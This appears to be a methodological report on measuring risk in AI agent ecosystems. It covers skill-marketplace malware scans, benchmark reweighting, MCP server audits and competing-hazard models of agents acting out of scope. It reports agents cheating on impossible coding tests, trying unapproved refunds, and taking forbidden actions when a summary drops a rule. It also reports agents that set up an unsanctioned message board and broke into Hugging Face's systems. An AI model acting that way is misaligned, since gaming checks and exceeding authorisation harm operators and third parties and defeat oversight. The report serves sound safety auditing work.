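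People may not install a component even when it works. *Agent Skills* (2026) compared the skills developers publish with the ones users install. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular job. Web-search skills made up only 1.4% of listings but averaged 1,268 downloads each, more than any other category, while skills that control local files averaged 42. An estimate of what users have installed should therefore give a web-search listing, on average, about 30 times the weight of a local-file listing.

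If a fault affected every web-search skill and no others, and the other skills averaged 100 downloads, the fault would appear in 1.4% of listings but 15% of downloads. A fault confined to local-file skills would have a smaller share of downloads than of listings. Weighting by downloads can raise or lower a fault's share, depending on which skills have it, so an auditor can't apply a standard discount to listing counts.

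Other marketplaces are just as uneven. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that fewer than 10% of the 26,502 skills on ClawHub had more than 1,000 downloads. On skills.sh, 53% of the 123,319 English-language skills in *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) had fewer than ten downloads a week. That study then selected highly starred repositories, removed skills with duplicate names and kept one skill per repository, which left 241 skills. This sampling suits a study of how people write skills, but it counts a repository with many heavily used skills the same as a repository with only one skill.

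*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) excluded skills at both ends of the popularity range. It left out skills that nobody installs, because they expose nobody, and the most popular skills, because others already scrutinise them. Leaving out the most popular skills makes sense for finding overlooked problems, but those skills have the most users. The paper states that its popularity bands describe how it drew its 6,309 listings, not how popularity is distributed in the marketplaces.

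Even when a sample spans the popularity range, its shares can differ from those in real use if every server counts equally. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 50 servers from the top of a directory's usage ranking, 50 from places 201 to 250 and 50 from places 1,001 to 1,050. A plain average over the 150 servers gives the least-used group as much weight as the most-used.

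Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, because an installed skill may never run. *@skills* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an installed skill normally acts only if the model matches the user's request to the skill's one-line description. If the model misses the match, the user gets no notice. Yin and colleagues estimate that an agent can reliably trigger fewer than 100 installed skills, while developers have published 56,804. They promote a rival way of delivering skills, so the estimate deserves some caution.

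### Reweighting a benchmark to match production

An auditor who knows how people use a system can correct for a benchmark's mix. The auditor divides production into strata, which are groups of similar runs, such as order queries and refund requests, and then calculates:

production rate = sum over strata of (benchmark failure rate in the stratum × production share of the stratum)

This extends the earlier identity for P(F) from two groups to any number. It gives the right answer under three conditions. First, the auditor must know the production shares, which usually requires the operator's logs. Second, the failure rate within each stratum must be the same in production as in the benchmark. The earlier attack example also relied on this assumption. Third, the benchmark must include every stratum that occurs in production.

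The last condition can matter more than the size of the benchmark. In an invented example, order queries make up half of real use and fail 10% of the time, while returns make up 30% and fail 2% of the time. The benchmark has no tasks like the other 20% of real use.

| Stratum | Failure rate | Share of use | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order queries | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Returns | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
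| Not in the benchmark | 0% to 100% | 20% | 0% to 20% |
| All use | | 100% | 5.6% to 25.6% |

The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 5.6% to 25.6%. More benchmark runs would make the 10% and 2% estimates more precise, but the range would stay 20 points wide because 20% of use would still be unobserved. Rescaling the two known strata to cover all use gives 5.6% / 0.8 = 7%, but this assumes, without evidence, that the missing stratum fails at the average rate of the others.

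The problem is worse when failures are rare. If the measured strata failed at 0.01% and 0.002%, the lower end would drop to 0.0056%, but the upper end would still be just over 20%. The auditor can narrow the range only with outside knowledge about the missing stratum. For instance, if the auditor had good reason to believe that it fails no more than 30% of the time, the upper end in the table would drop from 25.6% to 11.6%.

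### The case of UK Biobank

A benchmark may still measure how much an attack raises the risk of failure, even if it can't measure how common attacks are. For example, it might show that an attack multiplies the chance of a bad refund by ten without showing how many of a shop's customers attack its agent. Epidemiologists have debated the same distinction over UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people in Britain who were aged 40 to 69 when they joined. The study invited more than nine million people, and only 5.5% took part.

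UK Biobank's volunteers were healthier than the general population. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* reports that 15% of the men aged 45 to 54 in the study smoked, compared with 22% in the general population. For obesity, the figures were 25.6% and 31.5%. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* quotes UK Biobank's position that links between exposures and diseases generalise even if the participants aren't representative.

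Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020) tested that position in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank* by comparing UK Biobank with 18 surveys in England and Scotland that had an average response rate of 68%. They used hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which two groups die. People who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of those who never had in UK Biobank, and at 1.99 times the rate in the surveys. The links between other well-known risk factors and cardiovascular deaths ran in the same direction in both, though some differed in size. The link between smoking and lung cancer was weaker in UK Biobank.

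van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, reached a less comfortable result. They compared the volunteers with census records for the population that the study had invited. All 21 of the associations they examined differed, and a few had the wrong sign. In the census, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health, as anyone would expect. In UK Biobank, they were about half a point less likely to. One plausible reason is that frail older people stayed at home, so the older volunteers were unusually fit.

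The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Batty and colleagues studied established causes of death, while van Alten and colleagues mostly studied links among age, health, work and education, which themselves influence who volunteers. When van Alten and colleagues turned to lifestyle and mortality, reweighting changed most associations only slightly, but physical inactivity's hazard ratio for death rose from 1.34 to 2.03. In genetics, *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* also found that reweighting changed the size of effects more often than their direction.

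UK Biobank therefore supports a limited defence of benchmarks. A strong link between an ingredient and a failure may well hold outside the test, as long as the benchmark's builders didn't select tasks by both. But the evidence doesn't support using a benchmark to estimate prevalence, and Batty and colleagues report that UK Biobank's own investigators acknowledge their study has little value for estimating it. Even the limited defence is weaker for agents, because UK Biobank's volunteers came from the population being studied, whereas a benchmark's attacks are usually invented.

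Reweighting removed much of the bias in the same data. In the census, 9.3% of people reported poor health, compared with 4.4% of the volunteers. Reweighting raised the volunteers' figure to 8.5%, and across one main set of associations it removed 87% of the bias on average. Part of that reduction was built in, because the weights used the same variables that appeared in the associations. When van Alten and colleagues left those variables out of the weights, reweighting still removed about 69% of the bias. However, the half million reweighted volunteers provided only as much information as a representative sample about a third as large. The method also relied on a census with a 95% response rate, and no one has a comparable census of what people do with agents.

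Relying on trends and rankings instead of shares isn't automatically safe either. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) describes a survey of Facebook users in early 2021 that collected 250,000 responses a week but overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the United States by 17 percentage points. The survey was also poor at tracking changes over time and ranking states by vaccination rate. A panel of about 1,000 people a week, run with standard survey methods, came close to the official figures.

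Agent rankings on one benchmark don't reliably match those on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found that the rankings agreed no more than chance would produce (0.10 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). The benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, so the rankings needn't have matched, because a model can be good at refusing harmful users and still follow instructions planted in a web page.

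## Why do audits of public agent components report such different rates?

Three audits of Skills.sh, a marketplace for agent skills, report very different rates. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) examined 62,219 skills, of which scanners had flagged 19.29%. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 30,789 listings and confirmed 7 malicious skills, or 0.02%. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) scanned 2,512 skills and found no malicious ones.

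These studies of Skills.sh used different detectors and different definitions of a bad skill. Skills.sh may also have changed between them, but that is unlikely to explain an 800-fold difference in reported rates. Audits of agents' permissions and of the servers that supply their tools report different rates for similar reasons.

### Permissions that a task does not need

An agent that only tells customers where their parcels are doesn't need a refund tool, and having one makes an unapproved refund possible. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) counted unneeded capabilities in 1,187 configurations, each pairing a stated task or role with the available capabilities. The configurations come from six sources, and the test for "unneeded" depends on the source.

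| Source | Why a capability counts as unneeded | Unneeded capabilities | Configurations with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI repositories | Two language models agree | 24.1% | 90 of 298 (30%) |
| n8n templates | Two language models agree | 8.4% | 36 of 219 (16%) |
| MCP servers | Two language models agree | 48.5% | 94 of 144 (65%) |
| SWE-agent runs | The agent did not use it in one run | 40.2% | 130 of 130 |
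| InjecAgent | It is an attacker's tool | 60.0% | 340 of 340 |
| Synthetic cases | The researchers added it | 61.7% | 56 of 56 |

CrewAI is a framework for building teams of agents, n8n is a tool for automating workflows, and SWE-agent is a coding agent.

InjecAgent's 60% rate results from the benchmark's design. Each of the 340 configurations has one tool that the user needs and an average of 1.5 that an attacker wants, so 1.5 of every 2.5 tools, or 60%, are unneeded. The user's tool also comes first in every list. Zhao and colleagues found that a rule that flags every tool after the first, without using their names, catches all 510 unneeded tools with no false alarms. The 60% therefore contains no information about how people configure agents, and neither do the synthetic cases.

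The SWE-agent figure is weak for a different reason, because it counts a capability as unneeded if the agent doesn't use it in one run. An agent won't use a refund tool in a conversation where nobody asks for a refund, but it may need the tool in the next one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is only a proxy. It also explains why all 130 configurations have at least one unneeded capability, since few runs would use every capability available.

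That leaves three sources with a common test, and their rates still range from 8.4% to 48.5%. Part of this spread probably reflects real differences between the components. An n8n template usually demonstrates one workflow, so there is little reason to connect extra tools to it, while an MCP server may serve many kinds of user, few of whom need everything it offers.

But the rates also depend on the rule for combining the two models' verdicts. Zhao and colleagues counted a capability as unneeded only if both models said so, and the models disagreed about 24.7% of the CrewAI capabilities. If one vote had been enough, the share of capabilities counted as unneeded would have been 48.8% instead of 24.1% for CrewAI, 20.4% instead of 8.4% for n8n, and 64.7% instead of 48.5% for MCP. The three sources rank in the same order under either rule, so the ranking is better supported than any of the percentages.

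### Scanners that flag different skills

A malicious skill can make an agent leak passwords or run an attacker's code, so marketplaces run automatic scanners on their listings. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. They gathered two of the marketplaces' own scan results, then ran an open-source scanner from Cisco and their own analysis based on the language model GPT-5.3.

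| Scanner | Flagged on ClawHub | Flagged on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | |
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | |
| Agent Trust Hub | | 13.8% |
| Snyk | | 7.7% |
| Socket | | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3-based analysis | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco's scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

The same tool flags 1.2 to 1.4 times as large a share of skills on ClawHub as on Skills.sh. On Skills.sh alone, the GPT-based analysis flagged seven times as large a share as Socket. Most of the nearly tenfold gap between VirusTotal's 36.2% on ClawHub and Socket's 3.8% on Skills.sh therefore comes from the choice of scanner, not from a difference in how dangerous the marketplaces are. The marketplaces may still really differ, since 44% of ClawHub's skills contain scripts, compared with at most 16% elsewhere.

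The scanners also differ in which skills they flag. All five scanners for Skills.sh examined the same 27,111 skills, so Holzbauer and colleagues could count how many flagged each one.

| Scanners that must agree | Flagged skills | Share of the 27,111 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 8,402 | 31.0% |
| At least 2 | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| At least 3 | 741 | 2.7% |
| At least 4 | 201 | 0.7% |
| All 5 | 33 | 0.1% |

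An auditor could report any of these percentages as the share of suspicious skills. Of the 8,402 flagged skills, 72% were flagged by only one tool. The GPT-based analysis flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged. Cisco's scanner flagged only 10% of the skills that the GPT-based analysis flagged, partly because the GPT-based analysis flagged about three times as many skills overall.

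Requiring more scanners to flag a skill before counting it as dangerous doesn't necessarily make the reported rate more accurate. The scanners use different rules and check for different behaviour, so a dangerous skill may trigger only the one that checks for what it does. If none of the scanners can detect a malicious skill's behaviour, they will all mark it as safe.

The 19.29% at the start of this section is lower than the 31.0% in the table because it covers more skills and apparently includes results from only the marketplace's own three scanners. The GPT-based analysis alone flagged 27.3% of Skills.sh, so the 19.29% can't include its results.

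The rate also depends on whether an audit counts skills or repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues report that 45.9% of the repositories behind Skills.sh contain at least one flagged skill, and that the figure rises to 61.4% among repositories with more than 1,000 installs. Popular repositories could have a higher rate simply because they contain more skills, since one flagged skill is enough to count the whole repository.

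### Adding repository context

A skill that reads stored passwords looks alarming on its own, but that behavior is ordinary in a password manager's repository. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many high-risk flags still seem justified when the surrounding project is taken into account. They randomly sampled 3,000 of the 8,153 skill-repository pairs in which both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-based analysis had flagged the skill as high risk, and could copy the repositories for 2,887. A language model then compared each skill with the project's description and up to three of the project's code files.

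Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. All of these pairs had a skill that two tools had already flagged, so 0.52% is not the share of all skills that are malicious, and an auditor can't use it to correct the 19.29%.

The count is also likely too low, because a pair stayed on the list only if the repository as a whole looked suspicious. A harmful skill in an otherwise respectable project would drop off the list, and an attacker can write a project description to match a harmful skill. Two reviewers checked a random sample of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all 18 that were still online to be benign. By the exact form of the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to 15% of such repositories being malicious. Most of the alarms were therefore probably false, but the sample is far too small to support a figure as low as 0.52%.

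### Counts of confirmed malicious skills

Wang and colleagues built a detector that traces how sensitive data could move between a skill's instructions, settings and scripts. One file might tell the agent to gather diagnostic information, another might name the folder that holds the user's passwords, and a third might send the result to a stranger's server. The detector flagged 620 of 150,108 distinct skills from seven registries. Two of the researchers reviewed all 620, with a third settling disagreements, and confirmed that 400 (0.27% of the collection) were malicious. Many of the other 220 contained commands that only looked risky, such as downloading and running an installer.

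Etteib and colleagues scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. Their detector uses a small language model to select the passages that receive most of its attention, and a larger model then judges only those passages. They compared the detector with a baseline in which the larger model reads the whole skill. Reviewers sorted the 359 flagged skills into four groups.

| Reviewers' verdict | Skills | Share of the 134,934 |
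|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 | 0.10% |
| Security-testing tool that could serve an attack | 80 | 0.06% |
| False alarm | 27 | 0.02% |
| Disputed | 121 | 0.09% |

The paper's headline precision of 83% is 131 / (131 + 27), which leaves out the disputed skills and the security-testing tools. Reviewers confirmed 36% of all flagged skills as malicious. If every disputed skill were also malicious, the number of malicious skills would rise to 252, or 0.19% of the collection.

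Both studies' confirmed counts are probably too low, because nobody reviewed the skills that no detector flagged. Etteib and colleagues also set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, and at that threshold their detector caught only 11 of 21 malicious skills in a laboratory test.

The overlap between their two methods gives a rough idea of how many malicious skills both missed in the marketplaces. The attention-based detector found 109 of the 131 confirmed skills and the baseline found 81, with 59 in common. Ecologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population after trapping it twice. Here the estimate is 109 × 81 / 59, or about 150 malicious skills, so both methods would have missed about 19. This assumes that a skill missed by one method is no more likely to be missed by the other. Both methods used the same larger model as the judge, so they probably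 missed many of the same skills, and the true number is probably higher.

Even the confirmed shares differ within one marketplace, ClawHub. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 of 37,858 listings (0.61%), and Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 of 30,228 (0.16%). One likely reason is that Etteib and colleagues concentrated on malicious instructions and largely excluded attacks through executable code.

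### Correcting a flagged share for scanner errors

If an auditor knows how often a scanner errs, a standard formula from epidemiology can convert the flagged share into an estimate of the true one. Sensitivity is the share of bad skills that the scanner flags, and specificity is the share of harmless skills that it leaves alone. Flags come from both groups:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

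Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the combined scanners behind the 19.29% have 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the true share is (0.1929 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1), or about 5.7%. With the same sensitivity and 82% specificity, it is 1.8%. All the error rates in this table are assumptions.

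| Specificity | True share if sensitivity is 90% | True share if sensitivity is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16.8% | 31.8% |
| 90% | 11.6% | 23.2% |
| 85% | 5.7% | 12.3% |
| 82% | 1.8% | 4.0% |

Lowering the assumed specificity from 85% to 82% cuts the estimated share of bad skills by two-thirds. When bad skills are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can produce most of the flags. Scanners with a sensitivity of 90% that raised false alarms on about 19% of harmless skills would flag 19.29% of all skills if only 0.3% were bad. The scanner results and the confirmed counts could therefore be consistent. Holzbauer and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no reliable set of labelled skills, and they treat scanner results as alerts.

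A scanner's error rates on one published benchmark may not hold for other sets of skills. Two of these studies tested Cisco's scanner and got very different results. Wang and colleagues ran it on a benchmark of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills and reported a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 77%. Etteib and colleagues ran it on 65 malicious and 13 harmless skills from their review. It caught 10 of the malicious ones, a sensitivity of 15%, and raised no false alarms.

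Holzbauer and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner on ClawHub, and it flagged 16.74% of skills. Correcting that figure for the scanner's errors gives a true share of −9% with the error rates from Wang and colleagues, and 109% with those from Etteib and colleagues. Both are impossible, so neither set of error rates can be right for the scan by Holzbauer and colleagues.

The studies' different test samples explain some of the conflict. Wang and colleagues took their malicious skills from attacks that were already public, which scanners are more likely to recognise. Etteib and colleagues used skills that their own methods had flagged, which favours those methods over Cisco's scanner. The studies may also have used different settings for that scanner, which can run with or without a language model.

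A detector's false alarm rate on a benchmark may not hold elsewhere, even when the same team built both. Wang and colleagues' detector flagged 5% of the harmless skills in their benchmark. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms in the seven registries, but it raised 220.

The correction also requires a scanner that flags malicious skills more often than harmless ones. Three of the five rival tools in Wang and colleagues' benchmark did not. One of them, Skill-Security-Scan, flagged 40% of the malicious skills and 50% of the harmless ones. With those rates, the formula's denominator is negative, so a higher flagged share produces a lower estimate of the true share.

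Mistakes in an audit's software can also distort error rates. Zhao and colleagues at first treated a language model's answer as "nothing flagged" whenever the model misspelled a capability's name. This happened in 5 of the 1,187 configurations, but one was an MCP server with 622 capabilities, 337 of them unneeded. Correcting the mistake raised the model's measured sensitivity from 74% to 84%.

A better approach is to measure the scanner's errors on the collection it scanned, by reviewing random samples of both flagged and unflagged skills. If Wang and colleagues had reviewed 3,000 random unflagged skills and found none malicious, they could have concluded with 95% confidence, using the rule of three, that at most 0.1% of unflagged skills were malicious, or about 150 in their collection. This takes a lot of reading, but without it there is no upper limit on the number of malicious skills,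 only a minimum of the 400 confirmed.

### Registry entries, repositories and live servers

Audits of MCP servers report different rates partly because "a server" can mean an entry in a directory, a folder of code or a program running on the internet. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) compares earlier scans with its own tests of servers that anyone could reach online. The sizes of four of these studies show how much their denominators differ.

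| Units | What the denominator contains | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| 67,057 registry entries | Listings, whether or not the server works | Searched the descriptions for patterns |
| 39,884 repositories | Published code, whether or not anyone runs it | Analysed the code and tried to exploit it |
| 7,973 reachable servers | Copies running on the internet | Checked whether they asked for a login |
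| 414 reachable servers | Running copies that Padilla could test | Sent test requests to the tools |

A server listed in a registry may not work. When Afsar tried to start a random sample of servers from the official registry, only about half responded. A sample of reachable servers avoids this problem, but it misses the many servers that people run on their own computers, which outsiders can't contact.

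Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the repository scan in *VIPER-MCP*, looking for places where text from a user could reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command, without a safety check. They then ran the server with an agent and varied the prompt until the attack succeeded or they gave up. This confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 39,884 repositories, or 0.27 per 100. Padilla reports 68 vulnerabilities in 414 servers, or 16 per 100, about 60 times as high.

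One server can have several flaws, so neither figure is the share of servers with a flaw. Sun and colleagues looked for three kinds of flaw in the code behind each tool and excluded problems with logins and installation, while Padilla tested for ten kinds, including missing access controls. The studies also define flaws differently. Sun and colleagues don't count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run system commands, but Padilla counts 687 tools that can run such commands without access controls as evidence of exposure. Live servers may well be more dangerous than the average repository, but these two studies can't show by how much.

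Padilla also tested only some public servers. Over four rounds in July 2026, he checked up to 4,110 web addresses per round and confirmed 640 different servers. He tested 414 of them and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access. Depending on how many of the other 226 used it, the share without OAuth among all 640 could be between 59% and 95%. The 640 are about 3% of the 21,000 public servers that the internet-scanning company Censys had detected by May 2026.

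The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in the third round, 41.6% had disappeared by the fourth, three days later. The total of 640 includes every server he saw during the month, and many of them were never online at the same time. A count like this gives a server that ran for one weekend the same weight as one that ran all year.

### Pooled averages and the next marketplace

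Zhao and colleagues' six sources together contain 6,734 capabilities, of which 43.0% are unneeded. Across the same sources, 62.8% of configurations have at least one unneeded capability. Zhao and colleagues report these pooled figures but base their conclusions mainly on the separate sources.

The pooled figures describe a mix of sources that exists only in this dataset. The MCP servers make up 12% of the configurations but 45% of the capabilities, because some of them offer many tools. InjecAgent contributes 340 configurations because Zhao and colleagues took at most 20 for each of its 17 user tools. If they had taken 40, and every additional configuration had an unneeded tool by construction, the pooled share of configurations with an unneeded tool would have risen from 62.8% to 71.1% without any change in the agents themselves.

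A second problem with averages is that rates vary between registries even when the detector and the definition stay the same. Wang and colleagues applied one detector and one review procedure to all seven registries, and the confirmed shares still differ by a factor of 27. These shares are slightly too low because the listings in this table include duplicates that they later removed.

| Registry | Listings | Confirmed malicious | Share |
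|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 37,858 | 230 | 0.61% |
| Skills.rest | 9,643 | 58 | 0.60% |
| SkillsMP | 11,064 | 35 | 0.32% |
| Smithery | 10,598 | 20 | 0.19% |
| SkillsLLM | 30,734 | 25 | 0.08% |
| Skills Directory | 34,092 | 25 | 0.07% |
| Skills.sh | 30,789 | 7 | 0.02% |

Suppose someone wants to use these results to guess the share in an eighth registry. Because the shares span more than one order of magnitude, it makes sense to average their logarithms, which gives a typical share of 0.16%. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty about that average, and a 95% prediction interval expresses the uncertainty about the next registry. If m is the mean of the logarithms, s their standard deviation and n the number of registries, the intervals are:

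confidence interval: m ± t × s × √(1/n)

prediction interval: m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here t is 2.45, the standard multiplier for seven observations. Converted back to percentages, the confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 0.5% and the prediction interval from 0.007% to 3.9%. With more registries, the confidence interval would keep narrowing because we would know the average more precisely. The prediction interval would narrow much less because registries would still differ from one another. The confidence interval is therefore far too narrow to use as a forecast for a new marketplace.

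Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the seven registries as a random sample of similar registries. The researchers chose them, and another registry might have stricter checks or none. The interval also covers only skills that this detector would find and these reviewers would confirm.

Pooling is legitimate when the studies count the same thing in the same unit, make similar detection errors, and combine in proportions that match a population of interest. The 400 confirmed skills among 150,108 meet these conditions for one population, the distinct skills collected from the seven registries. The resulting 0.27% is a fair summary of that collection as long as the reader knows that the count excludes undetected skills. An average is also reasonable when the studies' rates differ by no more than chance would produce, but the rates here clearly differ by more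 than that.

When the rates differ, an auditor can weight them to match the population of interest, as with the strata in the previous section. Suppose a company takes 80% of its skills from ClawHub and 20% from Skills.sh, choosing at random from each site's listings. The expected share of confirmed malicious skills is 0.8 × 0.61% + 0.2 × 0.02%, or about 0.49%, which is nearly twice the pooled figure. If the company reversed those proportions, the expected share would be 0.14%, about half the pooled figure.

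## When the ingredient is present, does failure follow as often in production as in a test?

Reweighting a benchmark to match production works only if the failure rate when the ingredient is present, P(F | I), is the same in production as in the test. The rates may differ because a real shop may block actions that a simulated one allows, permit more or fewer attempts, or give the agent a way to stop. The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

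### Trying and succeeding

In Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, an agent's run is a series of attempts, any of which may go beyond what the operator has authorised. At each attempt, a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets the try take effect. The environment includes the harness's permission checks and the systems that the agent can reach. The chance of an out-of-scope effect at that attempt is:

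e = a × b

For the refund agent, an out-of-scope try is a request to pay a refund without approval. In a simulated shop whose refund tool always pays, b is 1. Suppose that a real shop's harness blocks 19 of every 20 such requests, so b is 0.05. Suppose also that a is 2%, that the agent gets 20 attempts, and that nothing else can end the run. The chance of at least one unapproved refund is then:

Simulated shop: 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 1)²⁰ = 33%

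Real shop: 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)²⁰ = 2%

The agent is equally inclined to misbehave in both shops. An auditor who knew b couldn't get the real shop's rate by multiplying the test's 33% by 0.05, which gives 1.7%, because an agent whose request is blocked can try again. The error grows with the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, the rate is 87% in the simulated shop and 9.5% in the real one, but multiplying 87% by 0.05 gives only 4.3%.

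Real runs can also end harmlessly. The agent may complete the authorised task, or it may stop safely by reporting that the task is impossible or handing it to a person. Bouke calls these chances competing hazards, because whichever ending comes first rules out the others. The retry budget, K, is the number of attempts the agent may make. If the budget runs out first, nobody learns how the run would have ended. When the chances stay constant from one attempt to the next:

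P(out-of-scope effect within K attempts) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

Here h is the chance that the run ends at a given attempt, for any reason. The table adds to the invented example a 10% chance of a safe stop at each attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of a safe stop per attempt | Simulated shop (b = 1) | Real shop (b = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 33% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 87% | 9.5% |
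| 20 | 10% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 17% | 1.0% |

Even in the real shop, an agent with unlimited attempts would eventually pay an unapproved refund if it had no safe stops. Safe stops end most runs before the agent uses the extra attempts.

*ImpossibleBench*, which Bouke cites, suggests that an agent can cheat much less often when it has another way to finish a task. Its coding tasks have tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when it could flag the task for a person. Besides giving the model another way to finish, this option may have made it less inclined to cheat, and the two effects can't be separated using the published rates. Either way, a benchmark without such an option could greatly overstate how often an agent cheats in a shop where it can call a colleague.

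A few studies have measured both attempts and effects. Bouke reports that in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), one model attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another evaluation in his audit, a model made an attempt in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Half of the runs with an attempt led to an effect in the first case and about an eighth in the second, so these results don't give a standard discount for blocked actions. An auditor also can't assume that the attempt rate stays fixed when the share of attempts that succeed changes, because an agent may give up after a block or look for a way around it.

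### What incident reports and evaluations leave out

Bouke audited 22 incidents and 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 to check whether public evidence contains what the model needs. In 20 of the incidents, the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside a sandbox.

The figure of 20 of 22 is not a reliable estimate of b because the incidents were selected by outcome, as in a case-control study. Developers usually write an incident report because something got through, so tries that the environment blocked rarely appear. The reports also omit how many tries failed before the one that succeeded. Only one of the 22 incidents happened in deployment, and the rest came from evaluations, internal tests and training.

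In 13 incidents, the agent carried on instead of stopping, and five reports don't mention stopping. In one incident, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times. An auditor who looked only at the outcome would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't try to stop.

The evaluations have different gaps.

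| What the evaluation records | Evaluations, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a violation of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as a separate outcome | 26 |
| Both of the above | 20 |
| Blocked tries separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| An exhausted budget separately from failure, at least in part | 20 |

Ninety of the 102 evaluations also don't state whether the agent knows its budget, which could affect how it behaves as the budget runs low. None includes every field needed to estimate the whole model. A typical published rate therefore combines the agent's inclination, the environment's permissiveness and one particular budget, and readers can't separate them.

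The individual counts are approximate. When a second coder reread a sample of 30 evaluations, the two coders agreed only moderately on several questions, including what counted as one attempt. But even when Bouke resolved every ambiguous answer in the evaluations' favour, no evaluation was complete.

### Tasks that cannot be done within the rules

In six of the 22 incidents, the agent couldn't complete its task within its authorised scope. Unless somebody intervenes, such a run can end only in a safe stop, an out-of-scope effect or an exhausted budget.

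OpenAI reported that in 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test set up an unsanctioned message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Bouke derives from the report that these unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

If the agents discussed 100 tasks, they discussed 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks (47%) and 7 of the 700 solved ones (1%). A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The ratio doesn't depend on the assumed 100, because changing that number would change both shares in proportion.

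The ratio of 47 is about discussion on the board, so it doesn't mean that impossible tasks made a break-in 47 times as likely. It also counts tasks instead of attempts, and agents may have made far more attempts at tasks they couldn't solve. Some of the 198 tasks may be possible but very hard.

Even so, the mix of possible and impossible tasks matters when applying a test's rate to production. If, for illustration, agents discuss 47% of impossible tasks and 1% of possible ones, they discuss 11% of the tasks in OpenAI's test. If only 1% of tasks were impossible, the figure would be 1.5%. Benchmark builders who favour hard tasks raise the rate in this way, although real customers also ask for impossible things, such as refunds on orders they never placed.

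### What agents did when a summary dropped the rule

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents fail when a rule is missing from the context, an ingredient Santos-Grueiro also studied. They gave agents ordinary jobs in simulated workplaces, with no attacker and always an authorised way to proceed. They independently varied three things: whether the agent was under pressure, such as a deadline; whether a summary of the earlier conversation left out the rule; and whether the agent had a tool that could carry out the forbidden action. A run counted as a failure only if the forbidden action took effect.

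Five models ran all eight combinations five times in each of six kinds of work, which makes 1,200 runs. The table combines runs with and without pressure.

| | No tool for the forbidden action | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Rule intact | 0 of 300 | 28 of 300 (9.33%) |
| Rule omitted | 0 of 300 | 165 of 300 (55%) |

The first column had to be zero, because an agent can't carry out an action without a tool for it. Pressure mattered less than the missing rule. When the rule was missing and the tool was available, pressure raised the failure rate from 49.3% to 60.7%.

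Another 600 runs bring the total to 1,800. Ying and colleagues used 250 of them to test ten new kinds of work with the rule omitted, the tool available and the agent under pressure, and 62% failed. When they repeated those 250 runs with the rule restored, none failed. In the last 100 runs, which covered four of the ten kinds of work, the earlier conversation was compacted into a summary that kept the rule, and none failed. When the summary left out the rule, 87% of runs in the same four kinds of work failed. That rate is higher than 62% because those four had the highest failure rates of the ten. Compaction is a poor proxy for the ingredient, because failure depended on whether the summary kept the rule.

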